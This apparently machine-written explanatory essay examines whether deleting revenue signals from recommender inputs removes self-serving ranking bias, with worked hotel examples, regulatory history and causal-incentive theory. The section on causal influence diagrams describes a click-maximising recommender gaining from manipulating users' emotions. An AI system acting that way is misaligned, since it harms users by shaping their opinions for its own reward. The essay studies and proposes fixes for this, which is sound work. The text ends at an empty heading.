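# Withholding revenue signals from recommenders, and whether it removes self-serving bias

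## How a recommender is trained and where the deployer's interest can enter

A recommender is software that selects items from a large stock and ranks them for a user. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, travel sites to order hotels, and brokers to rank investments. A chatbot that answers a question about where to stay does a similar job. The company that runs the recommender, its deployer, earns money from what users choose, and the amount usually varies by item. Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, put the base commission at Booking.com and Expedia at around 10 to 15 percent of the room price, plus up to another 10 to 15 percent from hotels that pay for a better position.

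A recommender is self-serving when it ranks items higher because they earn more for the deployer. One proposed fix is withholding, which means removing every revenue signal from the model's inputs and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. A revenue signal is any data field that records the deployer's gain from an item, such as commission, margin or ownership. How much withholding can reduce the bias depends on what the rest of the system does.

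### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

Scoring every item in stock for every visitor would take too long, so a recommender first fetches a set of candidates. Airbnb has more than eight million listings, and a typical search retrieves tens of thousands of them (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *JourneyFormer*). Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, shows a strip of similar items on each product page. The candidates for this strip are products that people tend to visit in the same session, and a filter then removes any that are unavailable (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025, *Clicks Versus Conversion*).

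For each candidate, the model receives input features, which are facts about the item, the user and the search. The Galaxus model uses price, ratings, traffic and past sales, among others. Airbnb's older ranking model used around 900 features, including amenities, cancellations, occupancy patterns and the price breakdown, and its successor uses fewer than 100. A hotel's commission rate could be another such feature.

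Training also needs past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, distinguish explicit labels, such as star ratings, from implicit ones, such as clicks and purchases. Commercial rankers rely on implicit labels because they are plentiful and easy to collect. Airbnb gives a listing the label 1 if the guest books it within seven days of the search, and 0 otherwise. Tripadvisor's hotel search used a graded scale, according to Li (2020), in *Handling Position Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Hotels Search*: 5 for a booking, 2 for a click through to the booking page, 1 for a click on the hotel's review page and 0 for no click. People chose those numbers, and different ones could have produced a different ranking. Neither scheme records whether the guest enjoyed the stay.

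Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its scores fit the labels, and the training objective is the formula that defines a good fit. Airbnb's formula works on a whole search at a time. The model gives each listing a score z. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total turns them into shares that add up to one. In a search that led to a single booking, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is minus the logarithm of the booked listing's share:

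loss = −log( exp(z of the booked listing) / sum of exp(z) over all listings )

If two listings score 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The loss is 0.31 if the guest booked the first listing and 1.31 if the guest booked the second. In the second case, training shifts the parameters so that listings like the second score higher next time. Airbnb repeats such corrections over about 900 million pairs of searches and labels.

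The trained model scores new candidates, and the site sorts them by score. Large shops often predict several outcomes for each item and combine the predictions into one score. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on e-commerce search, gives this score as s = Σ λₖ log xₖ, apart from a small floor that keeps the logarithm finite. The xₖ are predicted scores for clicks, cart additions, purchases, transaction value and other business objectives, and the λₖ are constant weights. Many systems then re-rank the list, which *E2E-GRec* (2025) says is done to suit business aims such as diversity, fairness and monetisation.

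Users click and buy from the list they are shown, the site logs what they do, and the logs become the next round of training data. *MERIT* (Quan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how, at the Chinese travel platform Fliggy, hotels with high past click and booking rates get better positions and so collect still more clicks and bookings. The logs are therefore a poor record of what users would have chosen from a different list.

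### Self-serving bias and the two hotels

User value is how good an item is for the user, apart from what it earns the deployer. Ranking the candidates by user value alone gives a reference list. Self-serving bias is any difference between that list and the one the site shows that the deployer's gain causes. The lists can also differ because the model misjudges what a guest wants, and such errors need not benefit the deployer.

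Hunold and colleagues built a reference of this kind into an economic model of hotel search. Two hotels are at opposite ends of a line, and each traveller has an ideal spot somewhere between them. The best-match ranking puts first the hotel that offers the traveller the higher expected value after its price. If the hotels are equally good and equally expensive, the ranking switches from one to the other at the midpoint. A booking site that maximises its commission income moves this switching point towards the hotel that pays the lower commission, other things equal, so some travellers who would do better with that hotel see its rival first. Hunold and colleagues use "bias" purely as a description, and they leave open that a site may have legitimate business reasons for departing from the best match.

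Suppose two hotels fit the same search. A chain hotel has a user value of 50 and pays the deployer a commission of 20. An independent hotel has a user value of 56 and pays 10, in the same units. The independent ranks first on user value alone. If the deployer adds commission at equal weight, the chain ranks first, 70 to 66. The chain is 6 behind on user value and 10 ahead on commission, so any commission weight above 0.6 reverses the order.

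A real site cannot observe user value, so it uses a prediction instead, usually the chance of a click or a booking. *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces* (Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski, 2017) tests nearly the same construction on Expedia data. It starts from a score u that reflects only consumers' preferences and turns it into log(u) + α log(p) + β log(m/p), where p is the room price and m is the site's margin. With both weights at one, the formula equals log(u × m), the logarithm of the expected commission.

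Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of setting β on 1.5 million hotel searches from 2016. With both, high-margin hotels scored 16.7 percent higher on a measure of how near the top they ranked, while the hotels that people clicked and booked scored lower, by 8.7 percent with one method and 5.9 percent with the other. These figures come from the training data, which the researchers call a clear weakness, so we can be more confident in the direction of the trade-off than in its size.

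The conflict between deployer and user is only partial. A deployer may still want user value high, because a satisfied guest comes back and brings in commission again. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023) warn in *Economic Recommender Systems* that a company whose recommendations lean too far towards profitable items can lose its customers' trust and then the customers. Sorokina and Cantú-Paz (2016) report in *Amazon Search* that even small improvements in relevance significantly affect Amazon's revenue.

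Openly labelled advertising is a separate matter, because users who see the label can allow for it. On Booking.com, an "Ad" badge marks a property that has paid for its place. But the company also explains in *How we work* (2025) that the commission a property pays can influence its position in the default order, called "Our top picks". This commission produces self-serving bias whenever it lifts a property above a better one. Members of the site's Preferred Partner Program, who pay a higher commission, have a thumbs-up icon, which is a partial disclosure because a traveller would have to know what the icon means.

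The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Pay-per-click listings occupy reserved slots that a site needs to mark clearly, whereas a hotel that buys a ranking boost with a higher commission rises inside the ordinary list. The authority collected the results of 785 searches in 68 cities from a large booking site in autumn 2020. It found permanent boosts on 37.1 percent of hotels overall and on 85.5 percent of first-page listings. It estimated that an average hotel in a city with many competitors would climb from position 397 to 114 by buying both a permanent and a temporary boost. The authority had only public data, not the site's figures on clicks and demand, so some of the apparent effect may come from the popularity of the hotels that buy boosts.

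### Five points of entry

Commission can push the chain hotel above the independent through the inputs, the labels, the training objective, the choice among finished models, or rules that staff write by hand.

The deployer's interest can enter most obviously through the inputs. If commission is one of the features, the model can tell the two hotels apart by what they pay. But a model trained only to predict bookings will put weight on commission only if it helps predict them. Travellers generally do not know the amount, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, but commission may still help predict bookings if the logs date from a time when high-commission hotels were already ranked at the top.

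The deployer decides what counts as success by choosing the labels. Suppose a booking is labelled with the commission it brought in instead of 1, so that a booking at the chain counts as 20 and one at the independent as 10. Training will then favour the chain even if commission is not an input, as long as other features let the model recognise the hotel. At Fliggy, Quan and colleagues built an index of merchant quality from nine indicators, including picture quality, refused orders and the hotel's gross sales, and they use it both as an input feature and as a label. This case is milder because much of the index concerns service to guests, and gross sales are not the platform's own income. But a platform that takes a percentage of sales earns more as they grow.

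The training objective determines which outcomes a model predicts and how much each one counts. Weiss and colleagues trained three models for Galaxus, to predict clicks, additions to the cart and orders respectively, and compared them on live traffic for twelve days in 2025. The models had identical features and equally large data sets, yet the order model raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click model did. The change took only a few lines of code. Shoppers may have gained too, since a purchase is better evidence of a good match than a click. Taobao, the Chinese marketplace, includes sales value explicitly in its formula. *A Generative Re-ranking Model for List-level Multi-objective Optimization at Taobao* (2025) defines the best list as the one with the highest weighted sum of click value, conversion value and sales value, with the weights set for commercial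 purposes.

Engineers usually train more candidate models than they launch, and the deployer's interest can also enter through the test that picks the winner. Airbnb required each new feature of its earlier ranking model to show a gain in bookings or nights in a live experiment. Zha and colleagues report that updating the record of a guest's behaviour in real time improved the ranking measures on stored data by more than 5 percent, but they did not adopt the change because the gain did not carry over to live traffic. Airbnb's rule is not evidence of bias, since bookings and nights are not fee income and guests want to find a place to stay. The same procedure could produce bias if the test measured commission income instead. If two models both lack commission data but one happens to put the chain first, a deployer that tests both and keeps the one with the higher commission income has chosen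 the ranking according to its own gain. The measure used in such a test and the training objective are both optimisation targets, meaning quantities that training, or the choice among trained models, pushes upward.

Finally, rules applied after the model has scored the items can favour the chain even if the model has no revenue data. Galaxus makes minor changes to the order for marketing reasons at this stage. eDreams, an online travel agency, tells customers that agreements with partners may influence the placement of similar offers, but only where the offers are already competitive. Nguyen and colleagues describe ad hoc business rules on top of a recommender as common practice. Some deployers use an optimiser for this step. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and Solodneva, 2026) presents one for the classifieds platform Avito that swaps neighbouring items to raise income from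 paid promotion, within limits on measures such as relevance. It increased revenue by 2 percent in a 14-day test over 56 million searches.

Withholding revenue signals changes only the model's inputs. If a booking site deletes the commission column, a booking at the chain can still have a label of 20, the objective can still weight income, the launch test can still favour the model that earns more, and a rule can still move the chain up the final ranking. At Fliggy, removing the merchant index from the features would still leave it as a label.

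## Deleting revenue data from the inputs

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers, drafted a rule that would have let firms eliminate a conflict of interest by removing data from their software. The draft, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), is the clearest official proposal for withholding data in this way. It would have covered any technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, from neural networks to lookup tables. This included robo-advisers, which are automated services that choose investments for their customers. About 10 million US households used one, according to a 2019 survey that the SEC cited.

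US law already requires advisers and brokers to disclose or reduce many of their conflicts of interest. The SEC thought disclosure alone was too weak for software, because a program can send a biased recommendation to all of a firm's customers faster than a warning could reach them. So it wanted firms to change the technology.

### The SEC's three steps

Under the draft, a firm first had to identify the conflicts of interest in each technology it used with investors. A conflict existed if the software took the firm's interest into account at all, even as one factor among thousands and whatever its weight. The firm also had to test the software before launch, before any major change and periodically after that. The SEC thought reading the source code would not be enough, because software can reproduce an older business practice that favoured the firm even if nobody wrote that preference into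 the code.

The firm then determined whether each conflict put its own interest ahead of the investor's. Many conflicts would not. For example, an adviser's financial model might show the fee the adviser would earn if a company grew. This would be harmless if investors did equally well whether or not the model considered the fee, but harmful if the model screened out investments with acceptable returns because the fee was too small. If the software was too opaque for the firm to tell, the SEC generally expected the firm to treat the conflict as harmful.

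Finally, the firm had to promptly eliminate a harmful conflict or "neutralize the effect of" it. It could eliminate the conflict by ending the practice behind it or by removing the firm's own interest from the information the software uses. To neutralize the conflict, the firm could leave the data in place but had to stop it from biasing the output, for instance by giving more weight to the investor's costs. The SEC's term is broader than the training technique of the same name, in which a model is trained with the revenue signal and then given one fixed value for every item when ranking.

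The SEC illustrated elimination with a robo-adviser that steers customers into funds its own firm sponsors, although cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could fix this by deleting all data that would let the software identify the firm's own funds. The SEC expected this to eliminate any bias in the firm's favour.

Taken literally, this standard requires much more than deleting an ownership column. A fund's name can reveal its sponsor, and so can its fees if the firm's funds are unusually expensive. But a robo-adviser needs to know the fees to serve its customers well, and the SEC suggested cost to the investor as a counterweight in the same example. A firm might therefore have been unable to remove everything that identified its funds without making its recommendations worse.

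The SEC anticipated part of this problem in footnote 178, which says that a firm has neither eliminated nor neutralised the conflict if it replaces a factor that favours it with a proxy for that factor. A proxy here is a remaining feature that partly or wholly predicts the missing signal. Elsewhere the SEC gave the example of software that tells investors to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only once customers have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning assets. The message may be good advice, but the withdrawals are a proxy for the firm's revenue.

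The footnote describes a firm that makes the swap itself, not a trained model that shifts its weight onto a feature already in the data. The draft accepted deleting inputs as a remedy but judged it by its results, so its general test would have covered the model too. The test was whether the firm's interest still came ahead of the investor's. A robo-adviser that had lost its ownership data would have failed if it still steered customers into the firm's funds at their expense. The SEC also warned that a model's behaviour can drift after launch and that its data may already lean towards profitable investments.

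The SEC withdrew the draft on 12 June 2025, together with other proposals from 2022 and 2023, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025). The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would start any future attempt with a new proposal. No firm ever had to comply, so this rule gives us no evidence of how well deletion works in practice.

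### The airline reservation rules

An older American rule about ranking factors did take effect, and the companies it covered had a strong motive to get round it. In the 1980s and 1990s, travel agents found flights through computer reservations systems, which were mostly owned by airlines. American Airlines' parent company owned Sabre, and United and US Airways were the principal owners of the company behind Apollo. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes this history. Travel agencies sold about 70 percent of airline tickets at the time of the report, and a screen showed only about seven lines of flight information. Agents were most likely to book the first flight listed, partly because it often suited the customer best and partly because it was first. Before regulation, every airline-owned system favoured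 its owner.

In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, banned the use of carrier identity in ranking. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) preserves the wording, which barred systems from using "any factors directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". Systems could rank by any service feature that did not reflect carrier identity, as long as they applied it consistently to all airlines and markets.

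Several owners found other ways to move their flights up. The 1984 rule applied only to each system's main display, so some owners added biased secondary displays. The department later got them to agree to stop this, and then banned it. Owners could also choose criteria that looked neutral but suited the way their own airline operated. American, for instance, asked the department to make other systems rely less on elapsed time (the total length of the journey). Its internal documents showed that ranking by this criterion tended to push American's flights down.

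The dispute over Apollo shows how such a criterion works. Apollo relied heavily on the gap between the departure time a traveller requested and the time a flight left. Suppose a traveller wants to leave at 9:00. A one-stop flight on a single plane leaves at 8:00 and takes four hours, while a connection through a hub leaves at 9:10 and takes six. Apollo's criterion favours the connection because it leaves 10 minutes from the requested time rather than 60, although most travellers would probably prefer the shorter trip without a change of plane. Neither departure time nor elapsed time identifies an airline, but the criterion favoured United and US Airways, which ran hub networks and sold many connections, over Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which did not. Alaska estimated that the new displays could cost it $15 million a year in revenue, and Midwest Express estimated its own loss at several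 million.

Frontier Airlines complained about a different criterion. Apollo listed connections on a single airline above connections between two airlines, and it treated two carriers that shared a flight code as one. At Denver, Frontier's jets competed with turboprops that a commuter airline flew under United's code. For a traveller changing to a United flight there, Apollo therefore ranked the turboprop connection above the Frontier one.

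The department responded in 1997 with two narrow rules. One required every system to offer at least one display without the single-airline preference. The other required each display either to give elapsed time a significant role in selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights above connections. After forbidding one kind of ranking factor for more than a decade, the department was now partly prescribing which factors to use.

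This history is good evidence that a company which loses an input but keeps its incentive will look for a substitute. The size of the damage is less certain, because the loss estimates came from the airlines that complained. Some of the disputed criteria were partly justified, since travellers generally prefer to stay with one airline, and this made it hard to say how much of the ranking preference for such trips was bias. People also chose these criteria deliberately, so we can learn little from the case about how much of a missing signal a trained model would recover by itself. The ban did some good, since system owners could no longer simply put themselves first in the main display.

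The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) abolished most of the rules on reservation systems. US policy has since turned to disclosure. The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) bans undisclosed bias in flight displays. A site that favours certain airlines must disclose this at the top of each page of results, under the eCFR's *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays*, which was still in force in August 2026.

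### Rules about outcomes

Article 6(5) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper (a very large platform designated by the European Commission) from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. It also requires the gatekeeper to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to its ranking. A regulator enforcing this article can look at the results page and does not have to show that the ranking software contains an ownership field.

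The European Commission told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be in breach of the Digital Markets Act, and confirmed this on 23 July 2026 in its *Case DMA.100193* (2026). Google had favoured its own services, including shopping comparison, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this breach and gave it 60 days to comply, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for a separate breach on Google's app store.

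The trade publication PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* explains the reasoning. The Commission asked whether Google offered a distinct service on the results page, whether other companies offered similar services there, and whether Google treated its own more favourably. It counted every form of relative prominence as ranking, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. For example, Google's product results had a dedicated tab at the top of the page that no individual rival had, and deleting revenue data from a ranking model would not remove that tab.

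The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had suffered harm, and the law requires the gatekeeper to show that its measures work. The Commission also let Google choose the method. Google could give its rivals the same prominence or remove its own.

An outcome rule can therefore catch bias from any source, but someone has to decide what counts as a fair result. Alphabet, Google's parent company, argued that another company's service was "similar" only if users could treat it as an alternative. The Commission disagreed and compared the tasks the services perform. The breach had lasted about 28 months by the time of the decision, and Alphabet had maintained throughout that its measures complied. The same day, rail, airline and hotel groups complained in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that the practical details of compliance were still unresolved.

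Equal prominence can also differ from ranking by user value, since a rival's service may be worse than Google's. The self-preferencing ban might not help with the two hotels, because a booking site that puts the chain first for its commission is favouring a customer rather than its own service. The requirement of fair ranking conditions might still apply.

US airline regulators were wary of outcome rules for similar reasons. In their 1991–1992 review, they rejected a proposal to require each system to show that its criteria met consumers' demands, because they did not want to second-guess the systems' choices. In 1997 the Department of Transportation considered a milder version, requiring criteria to be rationally related to consumers' preferences, but postponed the decision.

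### When withholding is enough

Withholding works completely when revenue affects the system only through a term that someone wrote into the ranking formula. With commission at equal weight, the chain hotel beat the independent by 70 to 66. If the site deletes commission, only user value counts, and the independent wins by 56 to 50. The SEC described a similar case, in which a firm's allocation tool gives extra weight to funds that share revenue with the firm. A handwritten boost works the same way. However, the deletion must reach every piece of code that reads the field, including any that runs after the model has scored the items.

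The effect of deleting revenue data also depends on the other terms in the formula. The Expedia formula of Nguyen and colleagues has one term for the room price and another for the site's margin as a share of that price. If every hotel pays the same percentage, the margin term is equal for all of them, so deleting it does not change the order. The price term still moves expensive rooms up the ranking, and those rooms earn the site more.

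For a trained model, the labels and the optimisation targets have to be free of revenue as well. Suppose again that the site labels each booking with its commission, and everything else 0. A model that learns to predict the average label from the remaining features will approach this value:

predicted label = chance of a booking × average commission among booked hotels with the same features

If the remaining features identify the hotel, the second factor is still 20 for the chain and 10 for the independent, as if the site had kept the commission column. If they carry no information about commission, the second factor is the same for every hotel and the model ranks by the chance of a booking. In between, some bias survives, in an amount that depends on how well the remaining features predict commission.

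If the label is 1 for a booking, the second factor disappears. The model may still be able to infer the commission from other features, but training rewards this only if commission also helps to predict bookings. Such proxies therefore do little harm by themselves when the labels and targets exclude revenue. This also requires that the bookings come from lists that commission did not shape, and that the deployer does not choose between finished models by the income they bring in.

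These conditions probably hold most often on simple sites that use a formula staff can read. Airbnb, which uses booking labels, meets some of them, but Taobao, which targets sales value, doesn't meet them.

Even where the conditions fail, withholding revenue data is easy to carry out and to inspect. Removing a field usually takes less work than redesigning a training objective. The SEC likewise expected a firm to act soon if it only had to change a setting or restrict access to data, and allowed more time for substantial new coding. An auditor can read a list of features but would learn very little from the weights inside a neural network.

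Withholding revenue data also ends the most deliberate kind of bias. Once the commission field is gone, an employee who wants to favour the chain has to restore the field or build a substitute, and either would leave a trace in the code. The deployer should still keep its revenue records outside the ranking system, because testing for remaining bias requires knowing which items earn more.

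## Optimisation targets that reward revenue

Suppose a booking site removes commission from its model's inputs but still trains the model to maximise user value plus commission. The model now has less information about what each hotel pays, but recommending higher-paying hotels still raises its score, so it will learn to use any remaining feature that helps identify them.

### The best score after deletion

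A short calculation shows how much of the bias survives. Let v be an item's user value, m the deployer's gain from it, and λ the weight the deployer puts on that gain. The target is then v + λm. Let X stand for the features that remain after the deletion. Two items with the same X must get the same score, since the model has no way to tell them apart. If training penalises squared errors, the best score is the average target among all items with those features:

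best score = E[v + λm | X] = E[v | X] + λE[m | X]

Here E[v | X] is the average of v among items with features X, and the second step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Deleting m from the inputs therefore replaces each item's commission with the average commission of items with the same features, but leaves the weight λ unchanged. An auditor may find no commission estimate in the system, because a single model can learn to predict the sum without estimating the two terms separately.

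In the two-hotel example with λ = 1, the site could delete commission but keep the brand. If every hotel in the chain pays 20 and every independent pays 10, the brand determines the commission. The chain hotel still scores 50 + 20 = 70 and the independent 56 + 10 = 66.

Deletion does help where the remaining features don't predict commission. Two hotels in the same chain might have negotiated commissions of 25 and 15. If they are otherwise alike, both now count as 20, and the site can no longer favour the one that pays more. If no feature predicted commission at all, the chain and the independent would both count as 15 (assuming equal numbers of each type), and the independent would score higher, 71 to 65.

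Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose the features recover a share s of the 10-point gap in commission. The chain stays on top if λ × 10s is more than 6, the independent's lead in user value. This requires recovering more than 60 percent of the gap at λ = 1, and more than 30 percent at λ = 2. A deployer that tunes λ to meet an income target would tend to raise it after the commission column is removed, which could unintentionally undo part of the effect of withholding.

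### Causal influence diagrams

Few real targets are a simple sum, but a more general result supports the same conclusion. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study which variables a system gains from influencing. They draw each decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One node stands for the system's decision, one or more for the utility it maximises, and the rest for other relevant variables. An arrow into the decision, called an information link, shows what the system can observe before it chooses.

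For a booking site that still uses its commission data, the diagram has these arrows:

- commission rate → ranking
- commission rate → commission income
- ranking → booking → commission income → target
- ranking → booking → quality of the stay → target

A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable raises its target. Everitt and colleagues define this by imagining that, under an optimal ranking, one variable takes the value it would have had under a different ranking, and nothing else changes except what that variable affects. The control incentive exists if this changes the expected target for every optimal way of ranking. Suppose the site puts the chain hotel first and the guest books it, for a target of 50 + 20 = 70. If commission income alone took the value it would have had with the independent hotel first, the target would be 50 + 10 = 60. The target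 changes, so there is a control incentive over commission income.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem replaces this calculation with a test that needs no numbers. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the utility, so the thought experiment always gives the same answer both times. To prove the converse, they take any diagram that has such a path and construct numbers for it that produce the incentive.

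Deleting the commission column removes the information link from commission rate to ranking. The control incentive can survive because the path ranking → booking → commission income → target does not use that link. To remove the incentive, the site has to break the path, most practically by taking commission income out of the target. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a variant in which training counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths.

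Everitt and colleagues fix one of their own examples by changing the recommender's target and leaving its inputs alone. A recommender that maximises clicks may gain from showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions no longer raises its reward. The booking site could similarly reward its ranker for the predicted quality of the stay, provided that commission had not shaped those predictions.

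Deleting inputs can stop a system from responding to a sensitive variable, but only if the inputs that predict the variable are deleted too. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race is not an input, but the best predictions still depend on it because, in this example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grades. The predictions stop depending on race only when the university also deletes the high school. Similarly, the booking site would have to delete the brand and everything else that predicts commission. It would then lose useful information, as the robo-adviser would have if it had deleted fund fees.

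Whether an input works as a proxy also depends on the target. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares two universities that both look at which department an applicant has chosen. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other secretly wants to shift the balance between men and women, and uses the choice of department as a stand-in for gender. Only the second university has any reason to infer gender from the same data. Likewise, a booking site that targets guest satisfaction may use a hotel's brand to predict whether its rooms are clean, while one that targets income will also use the brand to predict commission.

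The theorem uses only the structure of the diagram, so its result is the same for a commission weight of 0.01 as for a weight of 2. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of incentives. Applying the theorem also requires knowing the causal relationships, although many of them follow from the design of the system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain from control over a variable, from an intention, which concerns why a system chose its policy. We therefore don't have to suppose that a hotel ranker plans to earn money, only that training favours rankings that earn it.

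### Revenue under another name

A deployer can take commission out of the target and still reward it through some other quantity that moves with it. One common choice is sales value, the total price of what users buy. If a platform keeps a fixed percentage r of each sale, then for each item it shows:

expected fee = r × price × chance of a purchase

Since r is the same for every item, ranking by price times purchase probability gives the same order as ranking by expected fee. A room that costs 200 and has a 4 percent chance of being booked scores 8, while one that costs 120 and has a 6 percent chance scores 7.2. The more expensive room ranks first, although guests are 50 percent more likely to book the cheaper one. As with the price term in the Expedia formula, withholding fee data would not change this order.

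The chance of a purchase already reflects whether buyers think an item is worth its price, so multiplying that chance by the price treats a cost to the user as a benefit. One could argue that expensive items are often better and that people show this by paying for them, but their willingness to pay is already counted in the chance of a purchase.

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the shopping platform Shopee in which a language model helps to tune the weights of the ranking formula, with sales value as the main goal. In a seven-day test in one Southeast Asian country, sales value per user rose by 4.15 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from a 3.97 percent rise in average order value, since the number of orders rose by only 0.17 percent. Advertising revenue rose by 3.58 percent. These measures don't show whether shoppers found better products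 or the ranking steered them towards expensive ones.

Some systems openly include revenue in their target, which has a structure close to v + λm. *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) describes a ranker that chooses the layout of a results page. Separate models predict revenue, engagement and satisfaction with the whole page, and the ranker combines their predictions into a single reward. Engineers set the weights in advance from past statistics, such as the mean and variance of each objective. The context features that the paper names include the device type, the product category and how specific the query is. None of these is a revenue signal, but the system still optimises for revenue because the reward includes predicted revenue.

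Other deployers aim for revenue over a longer period. Quan and colleagues designed Fliggy's hotel ranker to optimise the travel platform's revenue, using a training objective meant to raise long-term revenue without giving up too much in the short term. This is probably better for guests than a target that counts only the next booking, but it does not protect guests who would return anyway.

Watch time is less directly tied to revenue, but optimising for it can have the same effect. Suppose a free video site shows one advertisement for every four minutes of viewing, and each earns the same amount. Advertising income is then proportional to total watch time. A user who wants to fix a leaking tap may find the answer in a three-minute video or in a twelve-minute one with three advertisements, and would usually be better off with the shorter video. A model that maximises watch time will favour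 the longer video if people watch it to the end, even though the model's inputs include no advertising data.

The goal of a larger system can also affect a component with a different target. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization*, tested a new model at Taobao that narrows down the candidates before the main ranking. They trained it only to predict clicks. In an eight-day test in June 2025, clicks rose by 0.57 percent, the conversion rate by 4.59 percent and sales value by 7.57 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Taobao's production system as a whole aims to maximise transaction value, so the items users saw already leaned towards high predicted value. The training data contrasted clicked items with others, including candidates the system had never shown. By learning to separate the two groups, the model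 would have learned some of what makes an item valuable to Taobao. The explanation is plausible, but the test did not isolate it, and a model that matches products to people better would also increase purchases.

Airbnb's booking target has no price term, although search ranking is one of the company's major ways of improving business metrics, according to *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025). An uncancelled booking counts the same whether it is for a cheap room or a villa, so the target does not reward a model for favouring the listing with the higher fee.

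### Choosing the most profitable of several models

A team can exclude revenue from a model's inputs and training target but still favour revenue by launching whichever model earns the most. Suppose the team has 20 such candidates, with different features or settings, and their effects on profit follow a normal distribution. On average, the most profitable candidate will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

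The effect on users depends on the correlation between profit and user value across the candidates. If both are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a model that is z standard deviations above the mean on profit will on average be ρz above the mean on user value. With ρ = −0.5, launching the most profitable model lowers user value by about 0.93 standard deviations (0.5 × 1.87). With ρ = +0.5, it raises user value by the same amount. The launch decision is therefore a second optimisation step, which can favour revenue even if the first does not.

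Adding candidates increases the pressure, but slowly. The most profitable of five candidates is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the most profitable of 100 is 2.51 above. Measurement error reduces the effect. If half the variance in measured profit is noise, the selected candidate's true profit is 1.32 standard deviations above the mean, and user value falls by 0.66 instead of 0.93.

These standard deviations may be small in practice. If user value has a standard deviation of 0.2 percent across candidates, a single launch lowers it by a little under 0.2 percent. But large sites launch new models repeatedly. Ten such launches would lower user value by nearly 2 percent, if each new batch varied as much as the first.

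The effect of rewarding revenue depends mainly on whether profit and user value are positively or negatively correlated across candidate models. A model that better predicts what people want tends to raise both, but one that shows more expensive items or more advertising may raise profit while making users worse off. On a mature site, where engineers have already found the easy improvements in relevance, changes in price and advertising may account for more of the difference between candidates. This is a guess, and the correlation could well be positive for many products.

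Deployers commonly judge candidate systems by sales value. *PageLLM* (2025) reports a week-long test on a shopping search engine with over 10 million users, in which sales value, which it calls the principal revenue metric, rose by 0.44 percent. Weiss and colleagues found that their click model for Galaxus brought no significant improvement in orders or sales value over a list without a ranking model, and concluded that optimising clicks is not enough when the aim is revenue. A deployer that follows this advice chooses even the training target by the revenue it produces.

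At Shopee, a system built by Cheng and colleagues automatically searches for ranking weights, trying 5,000 settings in each round of about four hours. People choose the goal and the limits once for each market, for example to maximise a measure of sales value while a measure of orders falls by no more than 5 percent. In one country, the predicted improvement in sales value rose from 18.2 to 41.6 percent over seven rounds, but the actual change on live traffic varied between −3.6 and +9.2 percent. Picking the best of thousands of noisy estimates would produce such a gap, so a large search does not necessarily have a large effect on shoppers.

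A limit like the one on orders is a guardrail, meaning that a new model must not worsen a given measure by more than a set amount. Guardrails can protect users when models are selected by profit, but only as far as the measure captures what users care about. They can also protect the deployer. *UGR* (2026) describes a new model that Taobao tested for its "Guess You Like" recommendations. Sales value rose by 2.10 percent in the test, and the researchers checked that two advertising measures had stayed within their required limits.

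*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a ranker for an on-demand delivery service, tested mainly on how many visits ended in an order and how often customers tried a new merchant. The first version raised orders per visit by 0.16 percent and the merchant trial rate by 5.5 percent. Advertising revenue fell significantly under two of the three versions, by 0.43 percent in one case. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the new ranking worked, because the advertising system still relied on a variant of the older ranker. A company that selected models by advertising revenue might have rejected the same ones.

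### Amazon's search ranking

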